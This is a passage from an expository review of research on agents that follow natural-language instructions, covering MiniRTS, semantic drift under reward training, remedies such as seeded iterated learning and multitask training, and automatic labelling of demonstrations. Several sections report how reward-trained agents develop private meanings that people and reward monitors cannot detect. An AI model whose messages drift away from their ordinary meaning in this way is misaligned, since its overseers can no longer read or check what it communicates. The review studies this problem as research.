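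Accounting for word order barely changed the prediction error, although the win rate rose by 3.7 points. Word order can change what an instruction means, since attacking a dragon with an archer is different from attacking an archer with a dragon. But people probably give one of those instructions far more often than the other, so the words alone are usually enough to tell which one they mean.

The instructor also benefited from the structure of language. When it processed each candidate instruction word by word, its win rate rose from 47.8% with 50 candidates to 57.9% with 500. When it represented each instruction as a one-hot code, its win rate peaked at 49.7% with 250 candidates and fell to 43.1% with 500.

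### Whether the orders governed the play

Hu and colleagues also watched their agent play. Most of its instructions were ones a person might have given, and the executor mostly carried them out as a person might have. It could often count correctly when told to build three dragons. But the executor sometimes acted without any instruction, and the instructor sometimes gave impossible instructions, such as to attack with a unit the agent did not have. Hu and colleagues did not measure how often any of this happened.

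They attribute the unprompted actions partly to imitation, since some of the people had done the same, and partly to the executor failing to learn how its actions should depend on the instructions. This failure can easily happen with behaviour cloning. If people nearly always order idle peasants to mine, the executor can learn to send idle peasants to mine without using the order. The failure would show only when someone ordered those peasants to do something else.

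The prediction errors show that the executor made some use of its instructions. The drop from 3.15 to 2.88 means that with instructions, it gave the recorded human actions about 1.3 times the probability on average. The errors don't show which instructions it followed and which its actions only happened to match.

One can test how orders affect an agent's play by giving it different orders in the same position. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) did this in MicroRTS, a similar game. Its instructor chose from 16 fixed commands instead of sentences. Each command had a measurable test of success, and by the end of training the executor passed each test at least 75% of the time.

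Some commands changed what the executor did. When told to build heavy or ranged units, it built only that type. But the command to attack moved the army no measurably farther forward than the command to defend did, even though the executor had passed the test for attacking 79% of the time. Leenders and colleagues found that the instructor gave the attack command only once an army existed, when the test was mostly easy to pass.

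This doubt applies less to Jiang and colleagues' executor. Its instructions were chosen at random from sentences that were false at the time, so it could not fulfill them just by playing well. A random agent completed about 0.2 instructions per episode, and the trained executor completed 21.5. The MiniRTS executor has no comparable result, because the orders in its training data were the ones that made sense in each position.

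Copying people also limited how well the MiniRTS agent could play. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* later measured a 30.3% win rate for the cloned agent against a pool of rule-based opponents, while the pairs of people had won 58.6% of their games against similar opponents. Hu and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as the next step. This would improve the agent's play but would no longer train it to use words the way people had.

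## How reward training changes the meaning of instructions, 2017–2021

Hu and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as the next step for their MiniRTS agent, but it was already known to cause semantic drift as a side effect. Researchers had first seen drift in programs that bargained, translated or described pictures, and they had tried several remedies. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, by Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, later analyzed drift mathematically in a very small game and tested another remedy in MiniRTS.

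### Bargaining and translation

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained programs to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had its own secret values for the items, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people and then practised bargaining for points. When both partners learned from reward, their messages moved away from human language. The Independent printed part of one conversation, in which a program wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me". Some of these conversations still ended in a deal. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared the repetition to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

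Lewis and colleagues avoided this by training only one partner on reward and keeping the other as a fixed imitation of people. They also made one update on human conversations after every four on reward. The reward-trained program averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against the fixed partner, up from 5.4. Against people, its average fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer conversations ended in agreement. The program had adapted to its training partner, though the drop may reflect harder bargaining more than changed language.

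Training agents to imitate people before training them with reward at least gives them a human language to start from. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) found in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that agents that start without a human language mostly invent codes that earn near-perfect reward but that people cannot interpret.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift more exactly by making two translation models cooperate. The first turned a French photo caption into English, and the second turned that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations of recorded talks. In the joint phase, the second model learned to predict the correct German caption, and the first received the reward

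R = log p(German | English)

which is higher when its English message makes the correct German more probable under the second model. Nothing in this phase compared the English with a human translation. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The ranges cover different language models.

| Training | English | German |
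|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second model only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both models, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for matching the photo | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with a reward for fluency | 21.6–25.1 | 26.9–27.7 |
| Both, with both extra rewards | 23.7–26.2 | 27.8–28.1 |

Letting the English drift added only 2.1 points to the German score. Training both models raised the score by 8.2 points, while training only the second model, which left the English unchanged, raised it by 6.1.

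One of the drifted models wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child". No training example linked the two words. In Lee and colleagues' printed examples, the second model still translated "punk" as the German word for child, so the swap did not lower the reward.

The fluency reward was the probability that a separate language model gave to the message. It restored much of the English, but the messages then contained too many quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from. The fluency reward also cannot detect a swapped noun, because "a punk is sitting on a rock" is good English. The photo reward measured how well another model could match the message to its photo. With both rewards, Lee and colleagues saw no swaps like "punk", and the German was also better than with the task reward alone.

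### Private meanings in ordinary sentences

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether people could still understand agents trained in this way. A speaker received two cartoon scenes and described one so that a listener could pick it out. Both agents earned a reward when the listener chose correctly. The table shows how often listeners chose correctly between two similar scenes, where guessing would be right half the time.

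| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| No human language, reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Caption model, no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Caption model, then reward training | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing its language | 79% | 69% |
| Unchanged caption model, reward trains the choice among 20 captions | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that started without human language worked almost perfectly with its own listener but was useless to people. Starting with a caption model helped, but reward training then made its captions harder for people to use. A penalty for moving the speaker's word probabilities away from those of the original caption model reversed less than half of this decline.

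The most successful speaker left the caption model alone. It drew 20 captions from the model and scored each one by

p(target | caption) × p(caption)

The first factor estimates how well the caption picks out the target scene, and reward trains only this factor. The second factor is the probability the caption model assigns to the caption.

Some of the drift was easy to see. One speaker wrote "it is camping camping", and another used "tree" for the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified pragmatic drift, which can't be detected by checking a sentence against the picture. To isolate it, they let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When reward trained only the choice of caption, people identified the target 92% of the time and the listener 88%. When reward also changed the networks both agents used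 to process the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96%, but people's fell to 88%.

In one of these games, the message was "Mike has a hat", but Mike had a hat in both scenes, so people could only guess which scene was the right one. The listener still chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or the brightness of the picture. Restricting agents to sentences written by people therefore does not stop them from developing private meanings.

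They also trained speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. This raised people's success with the penalised speaker from 69% to 75%, though another speaker became slightly worse. A speaker can also learn to exploit a listener's mistakes. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) traces semantic drift to listener models that are overconfident in their interpretations. It reports that speakers trained with a group of listeners avoid the drift and can communicate with new listeners.

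### Seeded iterated learning

The remedies described so far depend on human captions, photos or a separate language model. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried to keep the language stable using only the agents themselves. They copy a pretrained agent, the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains with its partner on reward for a limited number of steps and then writes messages for a set of examples. The student learns to imitate those messages, also for a limited number of steps, and the partner adapts to the student. They then copy the student again to make the next teacher.

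The method relies on a student learning regular patterns sooner than quirks. Ordinary grammar applies to every message, while a habit such as writing "punk" for "child" affects only a few, so a short period of imitation should teach the student more of the grammar than of the quirks. A separate language model usually assigned higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's, which supports this explanation.

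Lu and colleagues tested seeded iterated learning on the French–English–German task. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. They used a different training algorithm from Lee and colleagues, so drift does not depend on one particular reinforcement learning algorithm. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English score. When they switched it off partway through training, the English quickly deteriorated while the German kept improving, so further training could still cause drift.

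By one measure, the English messages did not become more informative. Lu and colleagues had another model use each message to find the right photo among 20, and that model's accuracy stayed the same throughout training. But with the first translator frozen, the German score rose by only 5.3 points instead of 12.6, so more than half of the gain depended on changes to the English. Some of those changes could be private conventions like the one about Mike's hat.

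A simpler alternative is to keep training on human text alongside the task, by minimising

L = L_task + αL_human

With α = 5, this gave slightly better English than seeded iterated learning, but the German score was 3.6 points lower. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that the English eventually collapsed, at about 150,000 steps, and that a larger α only delayed this. At the same point, the two losses began to push the model's weights in opposite directions. The weakness of seeded iterated learning was that its models gave lower probabilities to human translations. Lu and colleagues combined the methods by training each teacher on human text as well as the task, which prevented the collapse and gave the best English score of the methods they compared.

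### A game with two messages

These experiments showed that drift was common but did not explain when it would happen. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas studied that question in a game small enough to solve exactly. An instructor sees a triangle or a square with equal probability and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor receives only the message and pushes a red or a blue button. Both earn a reward if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square.

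Each agent has one adjustable number. The instructor's number θ_I is the probability that it sends "push red" for a triangle, and also that it sends "push blue" for a square. The executor's number θ_E is the probability that it pushes the button the message names. The agents succeed if both do the right thing, or if both do the wrong thing and the mistakes cancel. In the derivation, the expected reward is

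J = ½[θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)]

The expression in brackets is the probability of success, and the ½ affects only the speed of learning. J is equally high whether both numbers are 0 or both are 1. If both are 0, the instructor always sends "push red" when it needs the blue button pushed, and the executor always responds to "push red" by pushing the blue button.

Nothing in J favours the ordinary meaning of the messages. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves a related result for the written reasoning of language models rewarded only for correct final answers.

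Training changes each number in proportion to its effect on J. If the steps are very small, learning follows the equations

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½

dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½

where t is training time. Each agent adapts to the other. An executor that is right more than half the time makes the instructor better, while an instructor that is wrong more than half the time makes the executor worse.

Jacob and colleagues' first proposition is that if θ_I and θ_E start with a sum below 1, the executor ends at 0. Suppose the executor starts at 0.7, so that it mostly uses the words correctly, and the instructor starts at 0.2. The executor is 0.2 above ½ and the instructor 0.3 below. Under the two equations, the sum of these distances, −0.1, grows in size as eᵗ, and their difference, 0.5, shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. The executor's own distance is half of the two added together, so

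θ_E(t) = 0.5 − 0.05eᵗ + 0.25e⁻ᵗ

This reaches 0.5 when e²ᵗ = 5, at t = ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.8. By then the instructor has improved, but only to 0.28. After that, the executor is wrong more often than right, the instructor adapts to that, and both numbers fall to 0.

The probability of success rises throughout, from 38% at the start to 50% at the crossing and 100% at the end. A researcher who monitored only the reward would therefore not notice that "push red" had come to mean "push blue".

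With the executor at 0.7, such drift occurs only if the instructor starts below 0.3, which means it misuses the words more consistently than the executor uses them correctly. An instructor that chose its messages at random would have θ_I = 0.5, and the sum of 1.2 would lead both agents to the ordinary meaning. If the instructor's starting value were equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, drift would occur 30% of the time.

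### A second task for the same executor

Jacob and colleagues then added a second task with the opposite rewards, so that a triangle calls for the blue button and a square for the red one. A second instructor handles this task, but both instructors send their messages to the same executor. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that each instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. With an executor that uses the words normally, the best value is 1 for θ₁ and 0 for θ₂. The equations become

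dθ₁/dt = ½(θ_E − ½)

dθ₂/dt = −½(θ_E − ½)

dθ_E/dt = ½(θ₁ − θ₂)

If both instructors start with the same value, the last equation gives zero, because the two tasks push the executor equally hard in opposite directions. The executor therefore stays where it is while the instructors adapt to it. θ₁ then rises above θ₂, which, by the third equation, strengthens the meanings the executor already had. Jacob and colleagues' second proposition is that under these conditions an executor starting above ½ always ends at 1, whatever value the instructors share at the start.

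For an executor at 0.7 and two instructors at 0.2, the solution is

θ_E(t) = 0.5 + 0.2 cosh(t/√2)

where cosh(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, which can only grow as x increases from 0. The formula holds until t is about 1.6, when θ₂ reaches 0 and can fall no further. The executor is then at about 0.85, and it reaches 1 at about t = 2.3. The table compares this with the single task.

| Time | Instructor, one task | Executor, one task | Success, one task | Executor, two tasks |
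|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 38% | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 62% | 0.84 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The proof relies on the instructors starting at the same value. A value of 0.2 is a poor start for the first task but a good one for the second, so one instructor's misuse of the words balances the other's correct use. If the instructors started at 0.2 and 0.6, both would misuse the words more often than not. Under the same equations, the executor would then fall from 0.7, pass 0.5 at about t = 1.2, and end up inverted despite the second task.

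The tasks also have to conflict. If the second task rewarded the same buttons as the first, the executor in the example would still invert the instructions' meanings, because both instructors would push it in the same direction. Conflicting tasks protect those meanings because no single private code can suit two instructors who start alike but need opposite things.

Finally, representing each agent with a single number rules out many possible failures. An executor in this game cannot learn to push red whatever the message is, or to misread "push blue" while obeying "push red", though neural networks can do both. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that they built into their agents the assumption that different messages should lead to different behaviour, and they leave more general games to later work.

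### The same remedy in MiniRTS

For a more realistic test, Jacob and colleagues started with an instructor and executor cloned from human play, as Hu and colleagues had done, then trained both on a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The instructor still chose from 500 human instructions, so it could not write anything like "to me to me", and only the meanings of the instructions could drift. An instructor that composed its own sentences might also drift in grammar.

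They created new tasks by changing how strongly each unit attacks each of the others. In one variant, swordmen swap attack strengths with dragons, and spearmen with cavalry. In another, swordmen swap with spearmen, and archers with dragons. These variants resemble the opposed rewards of the small game, since a situation that favors building swordmen under one set of rules may favor building something else under another. Each variant had its own instructor. The instructors all started from the same cloned network and shared one executor.

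The table shows win rates against the rule-based opponents under the original rules after reward training, for comparison with the cloned agent's 30.3%.

| Rules used in training | Games per set of rules | With the instructor it trained with | With the cloned instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 15,000 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Original only | 45,000 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Original and two variants | 15,000 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
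| Original and two variants | 45,000 | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Joint reinforcement learning more than doubled the cloned agent's win rate, and training on several variants of the rules raised it further. But an executor that trains on three sets of rules plays three times as many games as one that trains on a single set. When both trained for a total of 45,000 games, the pair trained only on the original rules won 86.9% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the pair trained on several variants. Jacob and colleagues also compared multitask and single-task agents on three other variants, and in one of them the multitask agents won less often (79.4% against 82.2%).

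The last column tests for drift. The cloned instructor learned its words from people and never adapted to these executors, so it stands in for a human player. The multitask executor won 60.7% of its games with this instructor, compared with 48.4% for the single-task executor. Tripling the single-task executor's training raised its win rate by 21.2 points with its own instructor but by only 10.8 points with the cloned one. When trained on the same total number of games, the two executors do about equally well with the cloned instructor. Much of multitask training's apparent protection against drift on this measure could therefore come from extra practice.

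The fall from 76.5% to 60.7% does not show how much the language drifted, because reward training also improved the instructor's strategy, and the cloned instructor may give clear but bad orders. The cloned instructor also only imitates people, and no human players gave orders to the trained executors. In the picture game, the frozen listener's success rate was usually within a few points of people's, which gives some support for using models in place of people, but giving orders in a strategy game is a different task.

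Multitask training did better in other pairings. Jacob and colleagues trained instructors on three more variants that neither executor had played. With these instructors, the multitask executor won 73–88% of its games and the single-task executor won 57–75%. The multitask executor's lead shrank to between 2 and 4 points when the single-task executor had played the same total number of games. The multitask executor was clearly using the messages, since in a variant where it won 88.3% of games with the right instructor, it won only 33.2% with random instructions and 41% with an instructor trained for different rules.

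### How "swordman" came to mean spearman

Jacob and colleagues also checked which units the executors built when an instruction named one. They sent each executor randomly chosen messages and kept the cases where the message asked for a unit, as in "build 2 archers", and the executor began training a unit of any type. From these cases they estimated the probability of building each type of unit given the type named. If every word kept its meaning, the probability of building the wrong type would be zero.

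These probabilities added up to 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. Each unit name can contribute at most 1, so a total of 2.98 is equivalent to building the wrong unit every time for about three of the names and never for the rest. Multitask training reduced the total by a third, but the mismatch was still large. Jacob and colleagues report totals only for the two reward-trained executors, so some of the mismatch may have existed before the reward training.

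Because the messages were random, an executor was less likely to match an order just because the order suited the position. But the test covered only orders to build units, so it could not detect a change in the meaning of "attack" or "retreat".

Some names changed meaning more than others, and Jacob and colleagues offer an explanation for "swordman". Spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules. The executor chooses its actions partly at random, so it sometimes trains a spearman when ordered to train a swordman. The agents win slightly more often when it does, so training makes the mistake more likely. The instructor could achieve the same result by ordering spearmen, but the reward is the same whichever agent changes.

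The first proposition does not predict this kind of drift. In the two-button game, neither button is better, and the meanings invert only if the instructor starts out worse than chance. A MiniRTS instructor trained to imitate people probably starts out much better than chance. The meaning of "swordman" could still drift, because building a spearman was often the better move whatever the instruction was.

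Multitask training may still have helped for a reason similar to the one in the proof. An executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordmen probably loses some of the advantage it had under the original rules when it plays the variant where the two units swap attack strengths. How well multitask training protects against this misreading therefore depends on which variants the researchers include. If spearmen were the better choice in all of them, an executor could win more games in every variant by misreading "swordman".

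## Describing unlabelled demonstrations in words, since 2021

Imitating people keeps an agent's words close to their ordinary meaning, but people have to write those words first. For MiniRTS, Hu and colleagues needed pairs of people to type and carry out more than 76,000 orders. Demonstrations without commentary are cheaper to collect. A recording may come with a goal, such as "slice a heated apple", but no description of the steps.

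*Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021) introduced a method that infers the missing instructions for unlabelled demonstrations. The method is called (SL)³, for semi-supervised skill learning with latent language. In the main experiment, a tenth of the demonstrations came with written instructions, and the method generated instructions for the rest.

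### Segmenting, labelling and refitting

As in MiniRTS, the agent consists of an instructor and an executor. Here the instructor I receives only the goal g and the instructions it has already written. The executor E chooses actions until it outputs STOP, and then the instructor writes the next instruction. The probability of a demonstration d, together with its instructions m, is proportional to

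p(d,g,m,α) ∝ Πⱼ [I(mⱼ|m₁,…,mⱼ₋₁,g) × Πᵢ E(aᵢ|mⱼ,hᵢ)]

where α assigns each action to an instruction. The inner product runs over the actions in segment j, ending with STOP, and hᵢ stands for the images and earlier actions in that segment. Training looks for the network weights, the assignments α and the missing instructions that make the sum of log p over all demonstrations as large as possible. Even the annotated demonstrations lack α, because they list the instructions without marking where each one begins.

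Searching over all of these at once is impractical, so (SL)³ repeats three steps:

1. With the instructions and networks fixed, find the most probable way to divide each demonstration.
2. With the divisions fixed, write an instruction for each segment of the unannotated demonstrations.
3. Train the instructor and executor on the result, as if people had written all the instructions.

The first step needs an executor that has already learned something, so in the first round (SL)³ uses a hidden Markov model instead. This simple statistical model sorts actions into three groups, and a new segment starts whenever the group changes. This rough division placed 87.9% of actions correctly.

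For the second step, a labelling network learns from the annotated demonstrations to predict an instruction from a segment's actions, the next segment's actions and the goal. Unlike the 2017 search over descriptions, (SL)³ uses the labelling network's top prediction without checking how the executor would respond to it. This avoids favouring sentences that work only because the executor misinterprets them, but it also means that wrong labels can go undetected in training.

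The human instructions stay fixed throughout, and they tie the words to their usual meaning, as the recorded orders did in MiniRTS.

### Dividing five actions among three instructions

Suppose the executor gives the actions in a short demonstration these probabilities:

| Action | "Find the knife" | "Pick up the knife" | "Slice the apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step forward | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
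| Pick up knife | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Step forward | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Slice apple | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Let S(i,j) be the highest probability of the first i actions when they are split among the first j instructions. If instruction j takes over after action k, then, ignoring STOP,

S(i,j) = maxₖ S(k,j−1) × E(aₖ₊₁,…,aᵢ|mⱼ)

With one instruction, S(1,1) is 0.4 and S(2,1) is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With two instructions and three actions, "pick up the knife" can cover just the third action, which gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or the second and third, which gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.056. The program keeps the larger value, so S(3,2) is 0.14. In the same way, S(2,2) is 0.08 and S(4,2) is 0.028.

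"Slice the apple" can then cover the last action (0.028 × 0.6 = 0.017), the last two (0.14 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.025) or the last three (0.08 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.001). The second product is the largest, so the second step forward is assigned to "slice the apple". Tracing the choices back assigns the first two actions to "find the knife" and the third to "pick up the knife".

Reusing earlier results in this way is called dynamic programming. The demonstrations in the experiments average 50 actions. Fifty actions can be split among ten instructions in about two billion ways, but the recurrence needs at most about 25,000 comparisons.

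### Results in simulated households

Sharma and colleagues tested the method in ALFRED, a set of simulated homes where an agent does chores such as heating an apple. During testing, the agent received camera images and the goal but no instructions. An offline test counted a subtask as correct if the predicted actions exactly matched the recorded ones, regardless of which object the agent selected in the image.

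| Training | Subtasks correct |
|---|---|
| 10% annotated, other demonstrations unused | 52% |
| 10% annotated, other instructions inferred | 56% |
| 10% annotated, others inferred, no language pretraining | 49% |
| All annotated | 58% |
| True divisions between segments supplied | 65% |

The inferred instructions added four points to the 52% score, and annotating every demonstration would have added six. Supplying the true subtask boundaries raised the score by at least seven more points, so errors in those boundaries seem to have lowered it more than the missing human text did.

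On whole tasks, however, (SL)³ had a success rate of 0%. The rate rose to 16.1% with a navigation module from another system, and to 40.4% with a planner that had true information about the house.

The offline test scores each subtask separately, whereas a whole task fails if any necessary step fails. When tested on single subtasks in the simulator, the agent completed 74% of those that involved heating but only 13% of those that involved going somewhere. If a task takes four trips and each has an independent 13% chance of success, all four succeed about once in 3,500 attempts.

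Navigation was poor because the demonstrations never show an agent searching for anything. The borrowed module can explore, and the planner makes exploring unnecessary, so 40.4% is a better measure of the rest of the agent. The system that supplied the module scored 17.2% on its own, using plans derived from hand-written rules for ALFRED, so inferred instructions worked about as well as those rules.

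Most of the benefit of instructions may also come from separating walking from everything else. When Sharma and colleagues replaced each walk with a single teleport action, the average demonstration shrank to nine actions. (SL)³ then scored 55.6%, barely more than the 53.6% scored by a policy that mapped goals directly to actions.

### How good the inferred text is

Sharma and colleagues write that their method labels subtasks correctly, but they support this with one printed demonstration, divided into ten segments with sensible labels. They did not ask people to rate the labels, and they do not report how many were right in the paper or its appendices. The rise from 52% to 56% shows that the labels were useful for training, but this is weaker evidence that they were correct, since a consistently misused word can be useful too.

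Some of the text was also easier to infer than ordinary human instructions. Annotators had written directions such as "turn to the right twice", which an agent can't plan without knowing the house's layout. Sharma and colleagues replaced these with templates such as "Go to the microwave", taking the object names from ALFRED's formal plans. About half the sentences in the printed plans follow these templates.

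The printed plans cover 11 unusual goals. In training, the agent had seen objects heated only after slicing, but its plan for "slice a heated apple" correctly puts heating first. The plan for cleaning and cooling a carrot begins with "Find the lettuce", and the agent is then told to pick up a carrot. For "clean the bowl then slice it", the instructor wrote a plan to wash the bowl, fetch a knife and slice the bowl, which follows the request exactly, though a person would have asked what the speaker meant. Sharma and colleagues judged these plans as text and noted that turning them into actions would need more work.

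The plans include some invented details. For the goal "scrub some apple", the instructor's plan gave the apple's location as the trash can. The instructor receives no images, so this detail could not have come from observation and probably reproduces the kind that annotators include. A reader could easily mistake it for an observation.

Automatic labelling has since become common in robotics. *PDRVLA* (2026) uses subtask annotations for about 1.88 million episodes, and a vision-language model labelled the episodes that had none. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) uses a fully automatic pipeline that limits the model to 18 types of action but lets it name any object.

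Some teams have now done the kind of check that (SL)³ lacked. For *ProcVLM* (2026), people reviewed 92,465 automatically labelled recordings and rejected any with a wrong description or a boundary more than a second off. Only 49% passed, but the standard was strict, since a single error was enough to reject a recording. If each recording had five subtasks, an 87% chance of getting each one right would give about the same pass rate.

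Lu and Pan (2026), in *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, used a two-armed robot's motion data to divide recordings into segments and a vision-language model to describe each segment. Nine reviewers accepted 90.5% of the divisions they could judge but only 78.7% of the descriptions of what an arm was doing.

### Describing a single demonstration

Weir, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language*, measured the accuracy of inferred text directly. Their agent watches one demonstration in a grid world modelled on Minecraft and must repeat the task on a new map. A describer first writes a description of the task, such as building a house on a field without walking on water. An instructor and an executor then work from that description.

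On unseen tasks, 69.3% of the descriptions matched the reference word for word, and 75.7% stated the goal correctly. The references were generated from templates rather than written by people, so these figures measure agreement with a program's wording. Weir and colleagues chose such simple English because they saw no need for the agent's parts to communicate in more varied language.

They also replaced the agent's text with correct text at different stages:

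| Text the agent used | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| Its own description, no instructor | 65.1% |
| Its own description and instructions | 68.4% |
| Correct description, its own instructions | 82.1% |
| Correct instructions | 97.2% |

The executor was nearly perfect when it received the right instructions, so most failures came from writing the wrong text. The describer and the instructor each accounted for about 14 or 15 points. The gap between 25.2% and 65.1% is harder to interpret because the agent without text never trained on descriptions, and Mu and colleagues had found in image classification that such training can help even if the model later writes nothing.

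Task success was again a poor guide to whether the text was right. The description matched the reference in only 0.9% of navigation tasks, yet the agent completed 46.5% of them. The agent without text completed 45.6%, so perhaps both often reached the target by wandering.

Restrictions also seem to have got lost between parts of the agent. The executor never receives the description, so the instructor has to repeat any warning about terrain. In tasks with one kind of penalised terrain, the full agent stepped on it 19 times on average, compared with 12 for the version without an instructor and 7 for the program that gave the demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the agents took different amounts of time, but it suggests how an agent could step on penalised terrain even if its description of the task warned against it.

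The describer mostly failed when familiar words appeared in new roles or combinations. It had learned to describe avoiding water and building on other terrain, but it never correctly described a task that involved building on water. In 49% of these failures, it got only the destination wrong, for example writing "field" instead of "water". For combinations of materials and objects left out of training, such as iron flooring, it named the goal correctly 15.8% of the time, but for longer tasks of familiar kinds, it did so 92.9% of the time.

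### Codes in place of sentences

The parts of an agent may not need English to communicate if simple text is enough. In *Natural Language Instruction-following with Task-related Language Development and Translation*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023) had their agent learn a code for each task and translated people's instructions into it.

A generator network receives the state before and after a change, such as moving the red ball in front of the blue one. In the standard version, it fills two slots with one of five symbols each and gives yes-or-no values to four relations, which allows 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 different codes. A second network uses the code and the preceding words to predict words in a human description of the change. Training adjusts the generator to make this prediction easier, without anyone specifying what the symbols or relations mean. A translator then learns to turn sentences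 into codes. The translator stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the policy, so reward cannot change which code a sentence receives.

The learned codes help mainly with paraphrases. In the world of coloured balls from the 2019 experiments, the policy with codes succeeded about 100% of the time whether each goal had one phrasing or nine. A policy that received sentence representations from a fixed language model fell from 95.3% with one phrasing to 60.7% with nine. In a simulated kitchen, a hand-made code with one entry per task worked about as well as the learned one, so much of the benefit there seems to come from giving every phrasing of a request the same code.

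The code also omits part of what people ask for. In some of the kitchen instructions, they ask the robot to open a door "quickly", but the generator receives only the states before and after the change, so its code cannot record how fast the door should open.

Jiang, Wang and Lu (2025), in *Discrete Latent Plans via Semantic Skill Abstractions*, represented the steps of a task with learned codes. Their method, LADS, needs one instruction for each demonstration but none for the individual steps. It cuts the demonstration into segments of equal length and matches each to the nearest of 20 codes. An executor learns to reproduce a segment's actions from its code, and an instructor learns to choose the next code from the human instruction and what has happened so far. An additional loss pulls the sequence of codes towards a representation of the instruction.

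Jiang, Wang and Lu tested LADS on a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. The agent needed the additional loss, which ties the codes to language, when it worked from images but not when it received object positions. From images, it completed 52.5% of familiar single tasks and 24.0% of combinations with the loss, and 6.2% and 1.1% without it. From object positions, it completed 68.3% and 30.0% with the weight of the loss set to zero.

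Using a limited set of codes also makes the agent commit to one subtask at a time. When asked to open the drawer and move a mug, a version that used continuous numbers instead of codes moved the arm along a path between the drawer and the mug, while LADS headed for one or the other. An instruction that named a single subtask could have the same effect. LADS outperformed most of the methods it was compared with, but none of them produced sentences, so the results don't show that codes work better than words.

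### Reading the codes

To find out what the codes meant, Jiang, Wang and Lu ran the trained agent on each instruction 50 times and counted which codes it chose. Codes 2, 3, 6 and 10 usually occurred with the instruction "open drawer". When the executor followed each code separately, codes 2, 6 and 10 moved the arm towards the drawer and code 3 moved it the other way, which the researchers think was the pull. The counts don't distinguish reaching from pulling, so a reader has to watch the arm to tell which is which.

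Pang and colleagues argue that people could work out what the codes mean from enough examples, but they did not test this. Such guesses are uncertain even in their own illustration, where an unnamed relation between a cat and some grassland could mean that the cat is standing on the grass or that it is above the grass.

A person who reads "Find the lettuce" in a plan for a task involving a carrot can spot the mistake before the agent moves, and could correct it by changing one word. Someone who hasn't studied the agent's behaviour couldn't spot the same mistake in a list of code numbers. But code numbers also can't mislead a reader the way the words do in the example of the apple in the trash can, because nobody would assume they already knew what code 3 meant.

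## Pretrained language models as sources of subtasks and rewards, since 2022

(SL)³ needed human annotations to learn that heating an apple involves finding it, carrying it to a microwave and switching the microwave on. A language model pretrained on human text can usually write those steps without annotated demonstrations. From 2022, researchers used such models to choose subtasks, suggest goals and write rewards. The model starts out using words in their ordinary sense, at least in relation to other words. But text alone doesn't teach it what a particular robot can do or what the microwave looks like on the robot's camera, so that information has to come from another source. Reward training can also change how the model uses words, as it did with the captions and orders in earlier experiments.

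### Choosing skills, suggesting goals and writing rewards

SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues introduced in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), paired a language model with a robot that had already learned a fixed set of skills. Each skill had a label such as "pick up the sponge". The language model gave the probability that the label was a sensible next step, and a separately trained network estimated the chance that the skill would work from the robot's current position. The robot ran the skill with the highest product:

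score = p(label | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | state, skill)

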